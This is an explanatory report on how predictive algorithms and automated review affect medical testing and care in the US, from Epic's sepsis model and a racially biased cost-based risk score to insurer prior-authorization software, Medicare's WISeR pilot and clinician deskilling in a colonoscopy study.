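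Epic reported that its sepsis prediction model had an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis will score higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area of 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, giving it a sensitivity of 33%.

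Only 12% of the patients flagged by Epic's sepsis prediction tool had sepsis, so staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. If they responded every time the score rose above 6, to find sepsis that would develop in the next four hours, they would have to make 109 assessments per case, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021).

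The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figure comes partly from how Epic defined sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted on it. The model was therefore trained to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised. It also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment. The Michigan researchers excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened, since an alert is of little use by then.

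Epic disputed the findings, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first. It also said their cut-off would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can, and that ward doctors and nurses should use a higher one. A higher cut-off would reduce false alarms, but it would miss even more cases than the two-thirds already missed. It also wouldn't change the area under the curve, which takes every possible cut-off into account.

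Epic's best argument was that the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis whom staff might otherwise have missed. These patients did not get antibiotics promptly, and finding them could have saved lives. But the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays in all, about 38 for each of the 183.

Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three studies with a total of 922,754 patients and reports an area under the curve of 0.65. Results varied widely between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Patients in those hospitals would probably have benefited most from a model that worked.

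In 2022, Epic released a revised model that no longer has the faults in the original's design and that hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and hospital stays at four American health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they set the cut-off at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

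| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The revised model is clearly better than the original, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. But a hospital that copied another's cut-off could set it far too high or too low, since a score of 14 in Michigan catches the same share of cases as a score of 37 at Emory. Staff must still deal with at least 21 alerts for each case that develops within 12 hours, which can lead to alert fatigue, where they dismiss warnings unread. The model gives no reliable score during a patient's first hour until a blood count is back, so the study left out 10% to 30%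 of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The study did not test whether the model reduces deaths.

### When cost stands in for need

The most influential study of a badly chosen target concerns extra care rather than tests. Many American health systems run programmes that give very sick patients extra help, such as more attention from nurses. To choose patients, they often buy a model that gives everyone a risk score. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* describes one widely used model, under which patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically and those from the 55th to the 96th percentile could join if their doctor agreed.

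The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but insurance records contain no measure of need. They used the next year's medical costs instead, since sick people's care usually costs more. But care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because Black patients find it harder to get care or have less reason to trust it. A model that predicts cost correctly will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

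Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) could show this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* because they had the model's inputs, scores and target, which outsiders rarely see. At the score that gave automatic entry, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black people made up 17.7% of those who qualified. That share rose to 46.5% in a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off.

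An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. The model did not use race as an input, so excluding race is not enough to prevent the problem.

Changing what the algorithm predicted reduced the disparity. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

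A hospital that wants to predict who needs a scan may mistakenly train a model on records of who had one, and the model will then reproduce doctors' habits. Abaluck and colleagues found that doctors scanned Black patients for lung clots less often than other patients, even though Black patients were at higher risk. A model trained on those decisions would give Black patients lower scores. It would also look accurate when checked against doctors' later decisions, because those would follow the same pattern.

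Using diagnoses as the target does not fully solve this problem, because doctors can only diagnose what they look for. Nobody knows what tests would have shown in untested patients, which is called the selective labels problem. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 60 people with a clot. If doctors scan a random half of the first group and a random quarter of the second, they will find about 30 clots in the first and 15 in the second. A model trained with everyone else labelled as healthy would estimate the risk at 3% in the first group and 1.5% in the second, although it is 6% in both. If the testing threshold were 2%, the model would recommend no scans for the second group.

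### Race in the kidney formula

In the kidney formula, by contrast, race was an explicit input. The 2009 version raised Black patients' estimated kidney function by about 16%, making their kidneys appear healthier. Guidelines recommended adjusting the estimate for Black patients until 2021.

American patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20. If a white patient and a Black patient of the same age and sex had identical blood results, the white patient might have an estimate of 19 and start waiting, while the Black patient would have an estimate of 22 and could not. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* notes that the race adjustment could therefore delay referral and listing for Black patients.

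The national transplant network required race-neutral estimates of kidney function for new patients on the list in June 2022. This did not help Black patients who were already waiting and should have joined sooner, so transplant centres also had to recalculate their waiting times. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 274 Black patients at one centre were eligible for a correction. Of these, 109 gained waiting time, with an average of 2.7 years and a maximum of 21. Another 104 gained none because the centre could not find the old laboratory results it needed, and nine patients had died.

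The change may also have unwanted effects. *Development and validation of a race-agnostic computable phenotype for kidney health* points out that a lower estimate can affect whether someone may be a living kidney donor, keep a patient on aggressive treatment when a lower dose might be enough, or prevent a scan that uses a dye unsafe for weak kidneys. By preventing such scans, a correction that gives Black patients fairer access to transplants could also cause undertesting.

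### How a cut in testing hides its own mistakes

If a model advises against a test and the doctor agrees, the hospital never gets the result that might have proved the model wrong. Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 patients a year for a disease and finds it in 100. It then installs a model that classes 500 of each year's patients as low risk and predicts that five of them (1%) are ill, when in fact 30 (6%) are. The hospital no longer scans any of the 500.

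| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 1,000 | 500 |
| Cases found | 100 | 70 |
| Scans that find the disease | 10% | 14% |
| Cases missed | 0 | 30 |

The hospital can see the first three rows. It has halved its scans, and a larger share of them find something, so the model appears successful. The fall in cases found could mean that the model is missing patients, but it could also mean that fewer people were ill that year. Some of the 30 missed patients will come back sicker, while others may go to another hospital or die without a diagnosis. If the developers later refit the model to the hospital's records, they will find almost no recorded disease among the 500 and may lower their predicted risk further.

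The hospital could protect itself by continuing to scan a random tenth of the patients the model clears, or 50 a year. It should find about one case every two years if the model is right, but about three a year if the true rate is 6%. If the model is right, the chance of finding three or more in a year is only about 1%. The drawback is that the hospital must scan some people it believes do not need it.

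A model that prompts more testing can distort the evidence in the other direction. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. Patients with untreated sepsis were therefore counted as not having it, so missing them did not lower the model's measured performance. An alert could also persuade a doctor to order both, which would make the patient more likely to meet the definition and the alert more likely to look correct. The study found no significant change in recorded sepsis after the revised model was introduced, which is somewhat reassuring. But all four health systems had already used the original model, so the earlier rates may have had the same problem.

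### One mistake in hundreds of hospitals

A doctor who forgets that amiodarone affects the thyroid endangers only their own patients, and a colleague may notice. In Boston, one changed code removed the thyroid reminder for every patient who started the drug. A fault in a commercial product can affect patients at many hospitals. By August 2025, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations were using Epic's revised sepsis model.

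Once somebody finds a software error, it is easier to correct than doctors' habits. The Boston hospital restored its thyroid prompt for everyone in a day, but no single fix would reach all the doctors who order lung scans too readily.

But a correction helps only the hospitals that install it. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used Epic's original sepsis model, three years after its replacement came out and four years after the Michigan study. A correction also doesn't undo earlier harm, as the transplant patients with missing laboratory results discovered.

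### How hospitals can check, and how many do

The simplest way to monitor these systems is to count how often each prompt appears. Wright and colleagues compared that count with the number they expected, allowing for weekends and gradual growth. A daily count would have quickly revealed the failure of the lead prompt, which stopped abruptly. The thyroid prompt faded slowly, so a count might have taken much longer to reveal the problem. A better check for that kind of fault is to keep a set of invented patients who should trigger each rule and run them through the software after every change. Wright and colleagues recommend testing both old and new rules this way, and having someone other than the rule's author do it.

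Counts are less informative for a risk model. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that sepsis alerts jumped at the start of the pandemic even though the hospitals had fewer patients. The count can't show whether the patients were sicker or the model had become less accurate. To find out, a hospital has to compare the model's scores with its own patients' outcomes, separately for different groups. Ideally it would first run the model with the scores hidden from staff, so that alerts could not influence the outcomes. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both sepsis models this way but could not, because the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

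Many hospitals now have predictive models to check. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 69% of American hospitals used such models in 2025, and that 74% of those hospitals had at least some from the company that supplied their record software.

It is less clear how many hospitals test these models on their own patients. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, collects figures from several surveys. In one, 47.4% of hospitals did not assess accuracy and 51.4% had no procedure for assessing bias. In another, 70.7% of hospitals that had adopted AI assessed accuracy and 56.9% assessed bias. In a third survey, 44% checked for bias locally. The figures probably differ partly because the surveys counted different things. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated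 With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, for instance, counted a hospital as doing a type of check only if the hospital had applied that check to most or all of its predictive models.

Even by the highest of these figures, more than a quarter of hospitals did not check for accuracy, and in every survey that covered both, fewer hospitals checked for bias. A hospital that does check for bias can still miss the fault in the cost model if it only tests whether the model predicts cost equally accurately for Black and white patients.

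## How do insurers use algorithms to decide which tests they pay for?

American insurers use software before a test, when a doctor asks for prior authorization, and again afterwards, when the bill arrives. Nobody at the Boston hospital wanted its thyroid prompts to disappear, but an insurer saves money whenever it refuses to pay for a test, so it is harder to tell whether a refusal is an error or a policy. Public debate tends to group the best-known systems together, although some of them have little to do with tests.

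| System | Who uses it | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EviCore's scoring software | More than 100 insurers | Scans, heart tests and specialist treatment | Before the test or treatment |
| PxDx | Cigna | Cheap tests and procedures | Afterwards, when the bill arrives |
| nH Predict | UnitedHealth | Stays in nursing homes and rehabilitation units, not tests | During the stay |
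| WISeR | Medicare, in six states | Almost entirely treatments, such as spinal injections | Before treatment or before payment |

### The path of a request

Suppose a doctor wants an MRI of a patient's lower back and the insurer requires prior authorization. The request usually goes through these steps:

1. The doctor's office fills in a form with the diagnosis, the symptoms and the treatments the patient has already tried.
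2. Software scores the answers or checks them against the insurer's guidelines. If the request passes, the office gets an approval at once.
3. If it does not pass, the company's nurses and doctors compare it with the written guidelines. They can approve it, but normally only a doctor can refuse it, as many state laws require.
4. After a refusal, the patient's doctor can send missing records, argue the case with a company doctor by telephone, or appeal.
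5. If the insurer rejects the appeal, the patient can often ask for a review by an outside doctor.

The patient's doctor can also give up on a test after it is refused. Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old from Ohio, became short of breath in the autumn of 2021, and a scan showed that his heart was pumping poorly. His doctor asked to examine his arteries by cardiac catheterization. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, had outsourced the decision to EviCore, which refused the request twice. The doctor then asked for a stress test instead, and EviCore approved it. Cupp had the stress test almost three months after the first refusal and died of a cardiac arrest about a day and a half later.

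The news organisation ProPublica reported the case in 2024 and asked four heart specialists to review it. Three thought the catheterization was appropriate, while the fourth would have started with the stress test. No one can know whether an earlier catheterization would have saved him. Even if the stress test was the better first choice, he waited almost three months for it.

### EviCore's dial

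EviCore belongs to the insurer Cigna but also works for many of Cigna's rivals, and its decisions affect about 100 million people. The news organisations ProPublica and the Capitol Forum investigated it using internal documents and interviews with former employees. Some insiders called the company's scoring software "the dial".

According to five former employees, the software estimates each request's chance of approval. It can approve a request but cannot refuse one. EviCore's staff must review any request that scores below a cut-off, which the company sets and can change. The company sends staff only requests that score below 75% if it wants fewer refusals, or everything below 95% if it wants more.

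In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 requests, 100 score below 75% and 400 score below 95%. If the cut-off is 75%, staff review 100 requests and, at a refusal rate of one quarter, refuse 25. If the cut-off is 95%, they review 400 and, at the same rate, refuse 100.

That probably overstates the effect, because the extra 300 requests are stronger. If the scores are accurate, reviewers will refuse between 5% and 25% of them, which adds 15 to 75 refusals and brings the total to between 40 and 100. Even 40 would be a 60% increase, caused by changing one number while the patients and the medical guidelines stayed the same.

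Cigna told ProPublica that EviCore uses algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care". It also said that the teams who develop the software and deal with clients work separately from the reviewers. This is compatible with what the former employees described, because software that can only approve requests still determines how many reach reviewers who can refuse them.

Another problem is that the score estimates whether EviCore's reviewers would approve a scan, not whether it would help the patient. A scan that meets the guidelines doesn't always help, and some scans that would help don't meet them. A federal audit in 2018 found that EviCore had contributed to inappropriate refusals for 30 patients because its cancer guidelines were out of date. In a later academic study, two of five experts who read EviCore's criteria for scanning the lower spine recommended against using them.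 EviCore says it updates its guidelines routinely, with advice from professional societies.

In Arkansas, which requires such companies to publish their figures, EviCore has refused almost 20% of requests in whole or in part since 2021. ProPublica contrasts this with a refusal rate of about 7% in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that Medicare pays to cover many older Americans. The comparison is rough because EviCore specialises in expensive procedures, while the Medicare Advantage figure covers requests of every kind.

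### Payment by savings, and requests nobody makes

Some insurers pay EviCore a flat rate for reviews. Others use a risk contract, under which EviCore takes over responsibility for paying the claims. If an insurer spends $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore cuts that to $9 million, EviCore keeps the $1 million or shares it with the insurer. A former executive told ProPublica that these contracts were far more profitable. In its sales pitch, EviCore promises insurers that they will save $3 for every $1 they spend on its services.

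Refusals account for only part of the saving, because doctors also make fewer requests. In 2019 EviCore showed officials from Vermont's Medicaid programme, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, that requests for radiology scans had fallen by 16%, and those for heart scans by 38% in a little more than a year. EviCore's refusal rate for heart scans had ranged from 6% to almost 15%. If 100 requests fell to 62 and EviCore refused 15% of those, it would have refused about nine, compared with the 38 that doctors no longer made.

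An EviCore executive called this the "sentinel effect". Cigna says it happens because doctors order fewer inappropriate services once they know the latest evidence, while doctors say they stop asking because the process is exhausting. The Vermont figures give only totals, so they don't show whether the requests that disappeared were mainly for inappropriate services, as Cigna's explanation implies, or also for appropriate ones.

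In the heart attack study by Mullainathan and Obermeyer, doctors on shifts with less testing cut useful tests as well as useless ones. If doctors respond to paperwork in the same way, they will also stop ordering some useful scans, and no record will show a refusal. Vermont's Medicaid programme defended EviCore's recommendations as sound, but later dropped prior authorization for advanced scans.

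### Cigna's refusals in bulk

Cigna's PxDx software, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checks bills for care that patients have already had. For each test or procedure, Cigna lists the diagnoses for which it will pay. When a bill pairs a test with a diagnosis not listed for that test, the software marks the claim for refusal, and a company doctor signs the refusals in batches.

In an earlier investigation with the Capitol Forum, ProPublica obtained internal records showing that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 refusals at a time in ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviews these cases.

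The list mostly covers tests and treatments that cost a few hundred dollars. A proper review by a nurse and a doctor can cost as much, so Cigna used to find it cheaper just to pay. Once refusing a claim cost almost nothing, Cigna could save money by refusing cheap tests too. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It predicted 17,800 more refusals a year and a saving of $2.4 million, or about $135 for each refused claim, and added the test.

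One claim that Cigna refused was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had persistent bone pain, and the test confirmed that he was deficient in vitamin D. Cigna called the test unnecessary and, on appeal, said that his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled the company seven months after the test.

A rule against paying for vitamin D tests has some justification, because doctors order too many of them and the Choosing Wisely campaign included them among its targets. But bone pain raises the pre-test probability of a deficiency. A doctor who opened the file would probably have seen that, whereas the software had only a pair of codes.

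Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". The company says that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screening and doesn't deny anyone care, because the patient has already had the test. The second claim is true for that test, but a patient who has had to pay $350 for one blood test may hesitate to have another.

### nH Predict and the lawsuits

UnitedHealth's nH Predict, which often appears in the same news stories, estimates how long a patient leaving hospital will need in a nursing home or rehabilitation unit. It bases the estimate on records of past patients and does not decide on tests. Families say that UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans then stopped paying at around the predicted date, whatever the patient's condition. UnitedHealth says that it uses the tool as a guide for planning care and bases payment decisions on Medicare's rules. KFF's *Examining the Potential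 Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) notes that Congress has investigated several large insurers over algorithms that sharply raised refusals to cover this kind of care.

A lawsuit that patients' families filed in Minnesota in 2023 alleges that when patients appealed refusals involving nH Predict, 90% were reversed. Critics often call this the tool's error rate. But according to the same complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and the reversal rate in such a small and unusual group cannot show how often the tool's predictions are wrong.

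In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims in that case but let the families keep arguing that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts with patients. The next month, a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit over PxDx continue. Neither judge decided whether the refusals were improper. Cupp's daughter also sued, but her lawyer dropped UnitedHealthcare and EviCore from the case.

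### Medicare's pilot in six states

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors directly, has rarely required prior authorization. On January 1, 2026, it began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Medicare's agency, CMS, hired a technology company in each state to review requests with the help of AI.

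The pilot began with 13 services, nearly all of them treatments, including steroid injections in the spine, fusion of bones in the neck, implanted nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes for wounds that will not heal. Only the impotence category mentions diagnosis. But EFF, a digital-rights group that obtained about 1,000 pages of records by suing CMS, found MRI scans on a 2025 planning list of services that CMS might add.

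A doctor can ask for approval before treating the patient, or treat first and then send in the bill. If the doctor has not asked, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays, so the doctor may not be paid for the treatment. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says most answers will come within three days, or two in urgent cases, and a clinician must review every refusal. Virtix Health, which reviews requests in Washington, adds in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* that AI may approve requests but not refuse them. EviCore's software has the same restriction.

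CMS pays the companies a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse a request or a claim. The American Hospital Association puts that share at 10% to 20%, according to HFMA, an association for hospital finance staff. KFF found that Medicare paid an average of $17,200 for a nerve-stimulator service in 2024. At that price, a company could earn roughly $1,700 to $3,400 for refusing one such service, before other adjustments.

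CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes several safeguards. A company loses the payment if the doctor wins on appeal or by resubmitting the request. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like, and the company pays for each new review. CMS also audits decisions and can dismiss a company that performs badly. These rules make it expensive to refuse a request when the doctor keeps pursuing it, but they do much less for a patient whose doctor gives up. EFF found that a poor score for accuracy and speed cuts a company's payments by only 5% to 10%, which is at most $340 on a payment of $3,400.

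**Delays.** About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, which handled requests in Ohio, warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Ohio clinicians still complained in March that patients were in pain, and one reported waiting more than six weeks for the tracking number that Medicare requires for payment. One request in the records had gone unanswered for 83 days.

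In the first three months, CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, and Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. Both companies said they had since fixed most of the problems. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks. Senator Cantwell's office, which published the survey, adds that Virtix let only the employee who had submitted a request see its progress, so a request could stall when that person was away.

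Some of the burden falls on patients who are eventually approved. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours each way for spinal injections. When he arrived in February, he learned that he now needed approval and had to come back a month later, so he drove ten hours in total for one injection.

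Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. By comparison, about 207,500 people in the six states had one of these services in all of 2024, though one patient can account for several requests. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* relays a report that in Texas, by contrast, 62% of requests are approved at first and 84% after physicians at the reviewing company, Cohere Health, have looked at them. Those physicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that did not pass at first. Cohere told the Texas Medical Association that it approves most online requests immediately.

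It is hard to say which state is typical. For its article *AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, Think Global Health asked Cohere and Humata, the Oklahoma company, about refusals, and both referred the question to CMS. The letters and surveys show that patients waited, often in pain, but as Hanson points out, the letters do not establish that anyone lost treatment they needed.

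In defence of the pilot, CMS says it chose a narrow set of services with a record of fraud or overuse, and left out emergencies and anything dangerous to delay. Needless surgery and injections can cause bleeding and infection, so a refusal can protect a patient. The pilot does not change what Medicare covers, and doctors whose requests nearly always meet the rules are supposed to earn an exemption.

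Critics in Congress have tried to end the pilot. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the plan to lawmakers before starting. In June a Republican-led House committee voted to defund the pilot, but the bill stalled. Olsen (2026) reports in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* that the Senate rejected a repeal on party lines on July 16. The temporary spending law that left the pilot running expires on December 11, 2026, so opponents may get another chance within days.

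### What happens after a refusal

The best national figures on refusals come from Medicare Advantage and are collected by KFF, a health research organisation. In 2023 insurers refused 6.4% of requests in whole or in part. Patients or doctors appealed 11.7% of those refusals, as KGOU (2026) reports, and insurers reversed about 82% of the appealed refusals. For every 10,000 requests, that is 640 refusals, about 75 appeals and about 61 reversals. In 2024 the share refused rose to nearly 8%, while the other two rates barely changed.

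People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and an appeal often supplies a document that the first request lacked. EviCore says missing information is its most common reason for refusing. The 82% is therefore weaker evidence that most refusals are wrong than critics suggest.

A random sample of refusals gives a better estimate. Pain News Network's *Medicare Pilot Program Will Use AI* cites a 2022 finding that 13% of refused requests met Medicare's rules. The federal health department's inspector general based that figure on 250 refusals that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued during one week in June 2019. MRI scans were among the services that insurers most often refused wrongly. The sample is small and old, but it suggests that wrong refusals are a minority and still affect hundreds of thousands of requests a year nationwide.

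Because so few people appeal, insurers seldom learn which refusals were mistakes. Similarly, a hospital that stops scanning patients classified as low-risk by a model seldom learns which of them needed a scan. Low appeal rates also make bulk refusals profitable. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal.

Language models may change that, since they can draft an appeal in minutes from the refusal letter and the patient's records. Start-ups such as Counterforce Health and Claimable already offer this. Suppose each appeal costs the insurer $300 in staff time. Cigna saved about $135 each time it refused to pay for the nerve test. If patients appealed 5% of those refusals, the appeals would use up an average of $15 of that saving. At 45% they would use up all of it, even if Cigna won every case. Insurers could respond by automating their replies to appeals too, and patients would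 then gain less. The success rates these start-ups advertise have the same weakness as the 82%, because their customers are people who chose to appeal.

### Does review save money or harm patients?

The case for some kind of review is strong. Under fee-for-service payment, doctors earn more when they do more. Yaver (2026), a critic of WISeR, accepts in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that this can encourage needless care. The heart attack and lung clot studies both found that emergency doctors order many tests that are not worthwhile. Software that approves the clear cases can give most doctors an answer in seconds and leave reviewers more time for the doubtful ones.

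Some of the figures used to support review are weaker evidence than they appear. In the document that set out WISeR, CMS cited an estimate that waste makes up about 25% of American health spending. The estimate comes from a 2019 review in the medical journal *JAMA*, which also counted high prices, fraud and poorly coordinated care as waste. Overtreatment was only about a tenth of the estimated waste. The largest category was administrative complexity, which prior authorization adds to.

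There is good evidence that review saves money on drugs. Economists led by Zarek Brot-Goldberg found in 2023 that prior authorization in Medicare's drug plans cut the use of restricted drugs by about 27% and saved roughly ten times what the paperwork cost. About half of the patients who went without a restricted drug took a related one instead, and the other half took nothing. The result may not apply to tests, because a patient who cannot have one drug can often take a similar one, but there may be no good substitute for a scan.

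Most of the evidence on savings from reviewing tests comes from companies that sell the reviews. EviCore's promised three-to-one return is based on the insurer's spending and leaves out the hours that doctors' staff spend on forms and the later cost of treating a disease that a refused scan would have found. Evidence of harm is also incomplete, because it consists mainly of individual cases, such as Cupp's, and surveys of doctors and hospitals, who lose income when insurers refuse to pay for tests.

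WISeR could provide better evidence, since researchers can compare the six states with others, but little of it will concern tests unless CMS adds scans. Its savings will also need careful interpretation, because CMS has separately cut what it pays for skin substitutes nationwide. These products accounted for 83% of Medicare's spending on the chosen services in 2024, mostly because their average price per service had risen from $2,300 to $21,200 in five years. CMS expects the payment cut alone to reduce spending on them by almost 90% in 2026, and KFF therefore expects the pilot's own effect in its first year to be modest.

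### The insurers' pledge

In June 2025 dozens of insurers signed a voluntary pledge, backed by the Trump administration, to require prior authorization less often and answer requests faster. Their aims include approving most requests immediately by 2027 and having a medical professional review every refusal made on clinical grounds. The administration announced WISeR within days. Asked about the apparent contradiction, a CMS spokesperson told KFF Health News that both efforts "serve the same goal of protecting patients and Medicare dollars".

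A year later, the insurers' trade group, AHIP, reported that its members had eliminated 6.5 million prior authorizations, an 11% reduction. But Sausser and Rayasam (2026), in *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process*, found that some insurers no longer intended to keep every promise and some had declined to sign an updated version of the pledge. Greg Murphy, a Republican congressman and doctor who had appeared at the launch, said the pledge had "no teeth".

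Cutting requests by 11% could cut refusals by much less. Going by AHIP's figures, there were about 59 million requests before the pledge. If insurers refused 7% of them, that would be about 4.1 million refusals. If insurers then stopped requiring 6.5 million requests, 99% of which they had been approving, they would save doctors a lot of paperwork but remove only 65,000 refusals, less than 2% of the total.

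Initial refusals at CommonSpirit Health, a large hospital group, rose by 7% in the first nine months of its 2026 financial year, according to the Hertel Report's *Prior Authorization Troubles Persist as WISeR Model Faces Scrutiny*. One hospital group cannot represent the country, but the rise is compatible with AHIP's figure if insurers have mostly stopped reviewing requests they would have approved anyway.

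## Do clinicians lose skill when software makes the decision?

When an insurer refuses a test, the doctor has already decided for herself that the patient needs it. If hospital software routinely makes that decision first, she may become worse at making it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. There is much less evidence that clinicians actually lose skills this way, and the best of it concerns finding growths in the bowel, not deciding whom to test.

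### Losing a skill, never gaining it, or learning it wrong

Deskilling means that a clinician loses a skill because software now does the work. Never-skilling means that a trainee doesn't acquire a skill because software did the work from the start. Berzin and Topol (2025), in *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, add mis-skilling, which means picking up the software's errors or biases.

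Suppose a hospital's software recommends which breathless patients should have a lung scan. A doctor who could once judge the risk of a clot well but no longer can has been deskilled. A trainee who has always seen the recommendation first may never learn to judge the risk. If the software underestimates the risk for Black patients, a doctor may learn to make the same error and keep making it when the software is off, which is called mis-skilling. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that mis-skilling can happen at any stage of a career, and that even a very experienced doctor may be close to a beginner with a rare condition.

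The usual explanation for deskilling is lack of practice. Germenis (2026) explains in *Ontological deskilling* that clinicians who hand a task to software get fewer chances to repeat it and to have their mistakes corrected, and their job shifts from doing the task to supervising it. A doctor who estimates a 5% chance of a clot, orders a scan and finds a clot learns something about her estimates, but if she only clicks "accept" on a recommended scan, she has no estimate to correct.

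Choosing whom to test seems to depend partly on practice. In the American heart attack study, more experienced doctors ordered fewer tests and matched them to risk better. Doctors could lose this skill, although the study did not examine whether they do.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is the standard measure of how well that doctor looks, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

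Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopy. As part of a trial, it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, to see whether the doctors' own skills had changed. The study excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, to give doctors time to get used to the software. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

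| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth, and only four of the doctors improved. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding a growth were 31% lower.

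Advanced adenomas are the most likely to become cancer, and the doctors found about as many of them per examination as before (0.063 against 0.062). They found cancer in eight unaided examinations after the change and six before it. Those numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they suggest that the growths doctors missed were mostly less dangerous.

The study measured how well doctors spot growths on a screen during a colonoscopy. Because every patient was already having the test, the results do not directly show how well doctors decide who needs it.

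### Did the software cause the fall?

The centres changed in other ways at almost the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the computer scientist Venet Osmani suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have found less.

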